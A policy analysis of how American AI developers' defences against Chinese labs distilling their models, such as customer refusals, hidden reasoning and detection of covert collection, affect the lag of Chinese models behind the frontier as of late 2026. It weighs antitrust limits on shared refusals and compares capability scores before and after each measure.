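Suppose five companies sell similar models. Refusing Chinese-linked customers costs each of them $200 million a year. Slowing the followers is worth $300 million to each, but only if all five refuse. If one company keeps selling, it picks up a quarter of the business the others turn away. These figures are invented.

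- If all five refuse, each gains $300 million − $200 million = $100 million.
- If four refuse, each of them loses $200 million, and the fifth gains 4 × $200 million × 25% = $200 million.

The fifth company does better by selling. The others can see this too, so probably none of the five refuses to sell. A law that made all five refuse would leave each $100 million better off. But if slowing the followers were worth more than $400 million to each company, the fifth would do better by refusing, as long as it trusted the others to refuse too.

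The problem is smaller for defences against copying. Remler and Hayum (2026) argue in *Adversarial Distillation*, a CNAS report, that helping a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from the copier's API fees. Consistent with this, Anthropic and OpenAI built their filters without a law requiring it.

Cloud providers have weaker incentives to stop copying, and the big American ones also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or answers with model developers, which protects privacy but may hide copying from Anthropic. Routers such as OpenRouter earn more when traffic grows. OpenRouter lets users limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but a copier can leave that setting off.

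### Moving to the next teacher

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that Chinese laboratories switch to another company's model when one becomes harder to copy. Anonymous sources told The Information that after Anthropic tightened its protection of Claude's reasoning, DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* summarises the report and warns that nobody has published logs or training data to support it.

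OpenAI then launched better-protected models on 17 November. Later that month, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because this had become harder to do with Anthropic's and OpenAI's (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The claim comes from one anonymous person, and Google, Meta and Moonshot didn't immediately comment. But the two reports are consistent with each company's defences pushing copiers towards the next company. The same person said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development, so switching still sets copiers back.

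The ECI gives a rough idea of how much a switch costs. Suppose that the best model a follower can still copy is 2 points behind the best protected one, and the frontier rises by about 15 points a year:

2 ÷ 15 = 0.13 years, or about seven weeks

So the follower loses less than two months. The loss grows as more companies protect their models. Take five American developers whose best models score 166, 164, 163, 160 and 155, and a follower whose own model scores 158:

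| Models protected | Best teacher left | Time lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 166 | None |
| The best one | 164 | 7 weeks |
| The best two | 163 | 10 weeks |
| The best three | 160 | 5 months |
| The best four | 155 | No American teacher is better than the follower's own model |

If the company with the 160-point model doesn't join the others, the follower still has a useful model to copy, however much the others spend. That company may have little reason to join, because a developer in fourth place has less of a lead to protect.

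The times are upper limits, because distillation supplies only part of a follower's progress, and Lambert has found that a smaller model is sometimes the better teacher. But an average score can hide a large gap in one skill. If Claude were much better than its rivals at long coding tasks, losing access to it would set back a follower seeking that skill by more than the table suggests.

A similar problem exists among the copiers. Remler and Hayum point out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil from that developer's model. Stopping five laboratories out of six might therefore achieve much less than it seems to, especially if the sixth publishes its weights.

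### Company rules, agreements and laws

| | One company's rule | Agreement among companies | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its own models | Members' models | Every American seller |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Often years, but an emergency order can be immediate |
| Expertise | Detailed view of its own traffic | Can spot campaigns spread across members | Intelligence on who is behind an account, but little view of traffic |
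| Legitimacy | A private choice about its own product | Weak, since rivals decide together in private | Strongest, since officials answer to voters and courts |
| Appeal for refused customers | To the company, or buy elsewhere | Possibly refused everywhere | Can be independent, but slow |
| Reach abroad | Wherever it sells | Wherever members sell | American companies, and some foreign ones |
| Trade politics | Little exposure | Little exposure | High exposure |

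Appeals matter more when a refusal applies to more developers. If Anthropic wrongly refuses a joint venture in Singapore, the venture can buy from OpenAI the same day. If the law made every American developer refuse it, the venture would have to win an appeal or use a Chinese model. An organisation on the Entity List can ask the government to remove it, but that doesn't help a customer that an overcautious supplier has mistaken for a listed organisation.

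Companies can see prompts and payment details, while the government can sometimes find out who is behind an account. Remler and Hayum want the National Security Agency to pass such information to developers and cloud providers, mostly in unclassified form. They also want the government to sponsor security clearances for a few of the companies' investigators. Both measures would help whether companies or the law decided whom to refuse.

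None of the three approaches reaches relays easily. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Enforcing an American law there would also require help from local police. Bans alone don't deter the larger relays. Remler and Hayum found that CloseAI, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

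Trade politics affects company rules much less than government ones. Washington has held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid a fight with Beijing, while Anthropic has kept its ownership rule throughout the trade truce. But that rule depends only on Anthropic's own judgement. Once its shares trade publicly, investors could press it to accept the business that OpenAI accepts.

### When rivals agree whom to refuse

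Companies could try to solve the collective-action problem by agreeing to refuse the same customers, but such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, lets a company choose its own customers but forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include joint refusals to sell.

The closest precedent is a 1941 Supreme Court ruling against a guild of American fashion companies. In the 1930s the guild tried to stop rivals from copying its members' dress designs by refusing to supply shops that sold the copies. The Court said the companies couldn't have justified the boycott even if copying had been unlawful. American AI companies that jointly refused to serve anyone linked to a copier would be doing something fairly similar. They could reply that they were refusing the copiers themselves and had national-security reasons, and modern courts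 are more willing to weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm.

A safety motive may not help much, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that agencies shouldn't trade competition for other benefits.

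The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could probably lawfully tell one another that a certain group of payment cards belongs to a copying campaign, if each then investigates and decides for itself how to respond. The risk would be much greater if they all promised to refuse any company with majority Chinese ownership, and greater still if they agreed to refuse American start-ups for using Kimi. OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's ownership rule with little risk if it did so independently.

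Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", mainly so that rivals could slow AI development together. The reaction shows how officials might treat a proposal about refusing customers, though his had a different aim. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

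*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says existing legal protections, such as the one for joint research, would only partly cover agreements to slow development. They would probably offer even less protection for a joint refusal to sell, since refusing customers isn't research.

Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. A company or industry body can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum could ask for one on copying.

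### Legal cover for sharing signals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about copying through the Forum by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Citing that report, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, says the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between rivals without replacing them. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026.

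ICLE wants the agencies to restore an old safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. That would hardly help the three largest developers, whose combined share is presumably far above 20%. ICLE's other proposal, a safe harbour for sharing information about cyber threats, would be more useful if it covered copying.

The antitrust treatment of cyber threat sharing is a good model for sharing information about copying. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't include prices. The next year Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust liability. Neither clearly covers information about copying, since copiers abuse a commercial service and don't need to break into a network. Remler and Hayum want the agencies to apply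 the 2014 reasoning to copying.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal note, points out that guidance binds only the agencies. Courts may find it persuasive, but a refused customer could still sue. The companies would also have to limit what they share with rivals to technical warnings, such as which internet addresses a copier used. How much Alibaba spends on coding tools is the kind of commercial detail that the 2014 statement did not cover.

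The Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, also limits what providers may disclose about their customers' messages. It makes an exception when a provider is protecting its own rights or property, but it's unclear whether OpenAI could rely on that exception to help protect Anthropic's.

Remler and Hayum suggest sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of text. If OpenAI and Anthropic receive the same suspicious prompt, their hashes match, and neither has to show the other what its customer wrote. Technology companies already use a database of hashes to find copies of terrorist images and videos. But with an ordinary hash, changing one word of a prompt changes the whole code, so the companies would need a looser kind of matching, which would produce more false alarms. Civil-liberties groups have criticised the terrorism database because outsiders can't check what is in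 it.

The Forum also has gaps in its membership. xAI, now SpaceXSI, wasn't a member in June 2026, and Remler and Hayum want routers such as OpenRouter to take part as well. Members' defences can still differ even when they share information. Google helped found the Forum, yet Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's models when others became harder to copy.

### What banks and clouds show

Banking shows how a law can solve the collective-action problem. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, so no bank loses customers by being the only one that asks. In 2018, another rule began requiring banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account. The 2001 Act also lets banks warn one another about suspected money launderers and protects them from lawsuits when they follow its conditions. AI companies have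 no similar protection designed for sharing warnings about copying.

But identity checks haven't stopped money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Banks also risk heavy fines for accepting a bad customer but usually face no penalty for refusing a good one, so some have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that serve poor countries. An AI company under a similar law would have the same reason to refuse any customer whose ownership looked complicated.

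Cloud computing shows how slow the law can be. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The department didn't publish its proposal until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and had not finished the rule when President Biden left office.

The proposal had one feature worth copying. It would have let the department excuse a cloud company from the identity checks if the company ran a good enough programme against abuse. A law on AI services could likewise set the aim and let companies choose the methods, because they can change a filter in a day.

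### Who wants a mandate

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic called for a "collective commitment" to keep AI from authoritarian adversaries and for strong export controls, but didn't ask Congress to impose the ownership rule on everyone. OpenAI wants closer coordination among developers, their partners and governments, according to Asianet Newsable. IAPS, a Washington think tank, argues that detection without penalties is unlikely to deter copiers and no single company can deal with the relays. It wants NIST to develop minimum defences, mainly to help smaller developers, cloud providers and routing services that lack the expertise.

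Anthropic would gain from a law that extended its ownership rule to competitors, since it already pays the cost of the rule and they don't. Critics can reasonably call that self-interest, but one would expect the same of a company facing a real collective-action problem.

Other critics think large companies want rules to keep out small ones. Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share the worry about an antitrust exemption.

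The worry applies to customer checks too. Suppose a compliance team costs $5 million a year. That is a quarter of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for the first half of 2026. The law could exempt small companies, but a small company with a strong model would then be the easiest to copy from. It would be better to exempt weak models, whoever makes them.

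The Trump administration mostly prefers voluntary action. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump described as "tremendous self-policing". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its controls cover how models behave, so they wouldn't require any company to refuse a customer. The best defences against copying so far are voluntary, but voluntary action has left OpenAI and Google free to sell to companies that Anthropic refuses.

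Some critics fear that a law would lead to licences for ordinary software. Fedasiuk cites the investor Bill Gurley, who argues that licensing open models as if they were a danger goes against free-market principles. Distillation is also common in American software. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed ones. A loosely written law against distillation could apply to both.

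The history of encryption controls partly supports these critics. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so Netscape offered most foreign users a web browser with weaker security. Foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

A narrow law could avoid most of these problems. Remler and Hayum propose that the president first forbid American companies to sell AI services to named Chinese developers, and impose full sanctions only if the copying continues. If OpenAI refused a named developer, Google could not legally take the business, and ordinary software companies wouldn't need licences. The named developers should be able to see and challenge the unclassified evidence. The ban would do little against laboratories that use fake accounts, so American developers, clouds and routers would still have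 to find those accounts.

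## How much time have the policies bought so far?

By early December 2026 the policies had probably bought a few weeks, and nobody could show they had bought months. The best direct evidence is a Reuters report that safeguards against distillation helped delay one Chinese model and slowed a second developer. Followers' measured lag behind the frontier shows no lasting change after Anthropic's ownership ban of September 2025 or its accusations of February 2026. No flagship model trained entirely under the stronger defences of autumn 2026 has come out yet.

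### Two reported delays

Reuters reported on 26 November, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, according to two people familiar with the matter, but hadn't done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Another person said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had turned to Google's and Meta's models for data.

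The claim about each company rests on one anonymous person, and neither company immediately responded. People close to a late project may also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than their own engineers. But the Moonshot claim is a little more believable because it undercuts the company's own position. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, while the source says that the company misses the data.

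Z.ai's delay was small when Reuters described it, because four days of November remained. Reuters' source said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. If that was a revised target, the schedule had slipped by about a month, and the safeguards explain only part of that. The source thought new American limits on computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

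GLM-5.5 is also a much bigger project, with about 3 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, builds on a model with 750 billion. Chinese developers have missed dates for other reasons too. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek held back a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

### The rule on overseas data centres

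Some Chinese developers use data centres in other countries to rent the Nvidia chips that export controls keep out of China. A Commerce Department rule on this practice, which does not address distillation, took effect on 19 November, a week before the Reuters report. It requires a licence for overseas data centres that provide companies based in China with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

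The rule can't explain much of a delay that had already happened by 26 November. Operators already providing the service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and VOA reports that the department will review requests case by case. Some deals ended sooner. For example, Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The most alarming forecast about Moonshot concerns this rule, not safeguards against distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One person with knowledge of its operations said the usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or longer if the company lost all its overseas computing power, and put Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. Moonshot may not lose all of it, since the department could grant licences and the company is looking for computing power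 in Europe.

A rough estimate shows why the threshold matters for large models. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that rate. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations.

750 × 10¹⁵ × 40% = 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over seven months

A developer that stayed just under the threshold could therefore repeat K2.5's training in seven months, but training a much larger model would take far longer. Moonshot may already depend on rented chips for its largest models. The White House says the company trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

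### Post-training now, pretraining later

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told VOA that blocking distillation slows post-training, so it should soon delay the updates that developers release between flagship models. Losing computing power slows the large pretraining runs behind the flagships, which takes longer to show.

Suppose a developer takes six months to make a flagship model, with four months of pretraining followed by two of post-training, and a policy doubles the length of one of these stages. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

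| Case | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Blocked distillation doubles post-training | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Lost computing power doubles pretraining | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Both | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |

The same doubling adds twice as much time in pretraining because that stage is twice as long. An update that reuses an existing base model skips pretraining, so blocking distillation would double its whole schedule, from two months to four. Chan therefore expects updates to be affected first.

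Z.ai's releases don't fit that pattern very well, though one company's releases over one autumn are weak evidence. It shipped the update, GLM-5.4, but was late with the flagship. Z.ai may have released GLM-5.4 to fill the gap, or it may have had enough data for an update but not for a much larger model.

The two stages also overlap more than in the example. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, so losing chips slows post-training as well. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones. The data-centre rule should therefore affect those two most, while safeguards against distillation affect anyone who was copying.

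### A late model and a longer lag

A late release doesn't necessarily make the follower lag longer for good. Take a follower that releases a model every six months, each matching what the frontier could do six months before. Each new model adds six months' worth of frontier progress. Now let a policy cost the follower two months in one of three ways:

| Lag at release | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
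|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Model 2 is late, then the follower catches up with its schedule | 6 months | 8 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Model 2 is late, and every later model starts late too | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Every model takes eight months instead of six | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months |

The Reuters report describes one late model, which fits all three kinds of delay. The three can't be told apart until the third model arrives. Only the second and third kinds would give policy-makers lasting time, and the third probably overstates what blocking distillation could do. The lag should level off, because a follower that falls further behind has better teacher models and more published methods to learn from, and it can build its own sources of data.

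The lag at release also leaves out the wait between releases. A follower that trails by six months when it releases a model, then releases nothing for six months, trails by about 12 months at the end of that wait and nine on average. If it waits 12 months instead, its average lag rises to 12 months, even if its next model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. The schedule change Moonshot fears would therefore add about three months to its average lag, before counting any loss of quality.

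Other Chinese developers may make up for a delay at one company, though, because the national lag depends on whichever developer is ahead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts China's dozens of strong developers with three American leaders. A policy that delays Z.ai by a month does not change the national lag if Alibaba or Moonshot releases a better model on time. Safeguards that affect every copier at once are therefore more useful for extending the national lag than a penalty on one company.

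### The record before autumn 2026

Epoch AI's scores allow a comparison of the American lead before and after the policies. For each leading Chinese release, the table shows how much earlier a frontier American model had scored at least as high on the ECI.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American model already at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
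| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 months |
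| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | about 156 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

Kimi K3's score needs an adjustment because it comes from SCSP's October report, while the other scores come from the June edition. Claude Fable 5 scored 163 in October but 161 in June. If the same two-point shift applies to Kimi K3, its October score of 158 would be about 156 on the June scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives a similar preliminary score of 155.5, based on early benchmark results, and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

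The lag doubled after Anthropic's ban of September 2025, from 3.3 months to about seven, but later shrank again. The best Chinese score rose by only 1.7 points between July and December, a rate of about 5 points a year, while the frontier was gaining 14. Between December and May it rose by 6.6 points, which is also 14 points a year.

This pattern could mean that the ban worked for a few months until the developers found other accounts, but it could equally be chance. Kimi K2 Thinking came out only two months after the ban, so much of the work on it was probably done before then. The July score is also uncertain, with an interval from 142 to 152, so the short lag that makes the others look long may be an error. In Epoch AI's earlier count, the lag already varied widely before the ban.

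Lags vary between models because developers release them at irregular intervals. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March 2026, scored just below GPT-5 and was nearly eight months behind it. A week later, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 1.3 points higher, just above GPT-5. The closest American model above it was Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag was 4.6 months, although no policy had changed that week. In the table, the lags after the ban typically differ from their average by about a month, so no single release could show whether a policy added a month.

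Scaling01 avoids this problem by fitting a smooth line to each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines. This method gave a gap of 6.1 months in July 2026, with no sign that Chinese models would catch up. But a fitted line hides sudden breaks, and a successful policy would cause a break.

The accusations of February 2026 also had no visible effect. The three later models in the table trailed by 4.4 to 6 months, slightly less than the models just before them. This isn't surprising, since publicity alone doesn't close the accounts used for copying, and Anthropic counted far more copying between May and July than it had reported in February. The companies might have copied even more without the accusations, but the available data aren't enough to tell.

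Another comparison points slightly the other way. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that an earlier study from October 2025 had found an average lag of three months. The extra month is consistent with a small effect of the ban, but a change in one or two releases could make about as large a difference.

US government tests also show no widening of the gap. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April, Inc. Russia reported. In June, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The two Chinese models come from different developers, so the fall from eight months to six doesn't show a trend, but it doesn't support the idea that the February accusations set Chinese models back.

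### What the autumn defences have changed

The best-known scores from autumn 2026 contradict each other. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares Chinese and US models on LiveBench, a set of general tests. It found that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It put the gap at 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

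A different index suggests that Chinese models have fallen well behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

Neither figure measures time. A 3% difference in score could take a month or a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, when Anthropic's new limits were weeks old and OpenAI's better-protected models were two months away, so the 3% mostly describes the period before these defences were in place.

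The other index changed its method during the autumn. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the original Kimi K3 a score of 57, ten points more than its successor got in November. The drop is presumably due to the new method rather than a worse model. The new version of the index includes more tests on which Chinese models do badly, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

Rankings are a bit more comparable than scores. In July, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3. By late November, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of that fall comes from the new tests, and some from strong American releases that would have happened regardless of the safeguards. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, but it doesn't explain how it reached that number. It also presents Epoch AI's estimate of six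 to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a general lag, although that estimate is for hacking skills.

Benchmarks can also hide a slowdown for a while. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail, and that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models. A developer that loses access to Claude could keep up its public scores this way while falling behind on work that the benchmarks don't measure.

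Measured lags also leave out models that American companies have finished but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag for this reason. Scaling01 thinks these unreleased models explain much of Kimi K3's apparent success.

Chinese developers can also reuse the data they collected before the autumn in their next models. That data will become less valuable as frontier models improve, so the defences should matter more for models released in the second half of 2027 than for those released in the first.

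In July 2026 scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, around 7 March 2027 (range 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027). If no Chinese model has reached that level by July 2027, something has probably slowed them. The delay alone wouldn't show whether the safeguards or the data-centre rule was responsible, but comparing developers might help. If a company with plenty of domestic chips still fell behind, that would suggest the safeguards were responsible.

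### How much time a perfect defence could buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the lag would grow by roughly 6.5 months if distillation stopped altogether, according to a summary in ChinaTalk. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between computing power and capability. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

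This implies a large effect on computing power. If each doubling of computing power buys the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings:

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months per doubling

6.5 months ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, or four times the computing power

So distillation would help a Chinese developer as much as quadrupling its computing power. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess that the savings are several-fold, but both estimates rely on the same limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. The method also credits distillation with some of the time that followers gain in other ways. ChinaTalk points out that followers can buy older training data and practice environments at a fraction of the original price, so it thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. If Beren and Lambert are right that distillation contributes little to the final model,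 distillation itself saves well under 6.5 months.

The safeguards haven't stopped distillation altogether. Suppose they remove a quarter of its benefit for good, because the companies now protect hidden reasoning well and ordinary answers badly:

6.5 months × 25% = 1.6 months

If the total benefit is three months, a quarter of it is about three weeks. Both results are close to the delay that Reuters described at Z.ai, but this is weak evidence because the quarter is an assumption. Extracted reasoning has reportedly fallen by 90% or more, but the benefit may not have fallen as much. ChinaTalk thinks following US developers has helped Chinese developers most in agentic coding, where much of the useful data stays visible.

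The table gives a judgement on each policy as of early December 2026. It includes the data-centre rule for comparison, because its effects will soon be hard to separate from those of the safeguards.

| Policy | Input denied | Likely effect on lag | Strength of evidence | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing customers in China or under Chinese ownership | An account with the teacher | Perhaps a brief slowdown in late 2025, no lasting one | Moderate: the lag shrank again while copying grew | Transfer stations, shell companies, American sellers without an ownership rule |
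| Terms against training rival models | The legal right to train on answers | None visible | Moderate: copying continued, with no known lawsuit against a Chinese laboratory | Ignoring the terms, or buying other people's conversations |
| Hiding reasoning traces | The teacher's worked method | Small, mostly in skills that no open model has | Weak: experiments on small students, no measurement of lag | Final answers, agents' visible actions, reasoning that another model reconstructs |
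| Detecting and blocking covert collection | Answers in bulk, and extracted reasoning | A few weeks so far, with a ceiling of about six months if all distillation stopped | Weak: one anonymous person for each of two companies | Less protected models, purchased conversations, data already collected |
| Limits on US open-weight releases (proposed) | A free base model and teacher | None at present | Moderate: the strongest open-weight models are Chinese | Chinese open-weight models |
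| Entity List or sanctions for distillation (threatened) | Chips and software, or nearly all dealings with Americans | None so far | None: Washington has announced no such penalty | Fake accounts, unlisted subsidiaries |
| Rule on overseas data centres | Rented computing power | Possibly six months or more between Moonshot's flagships, from 2027 | Weak: one anonymous forecast that assumes a total cut-off | Licences, clusters below the threshold, domestic chips |
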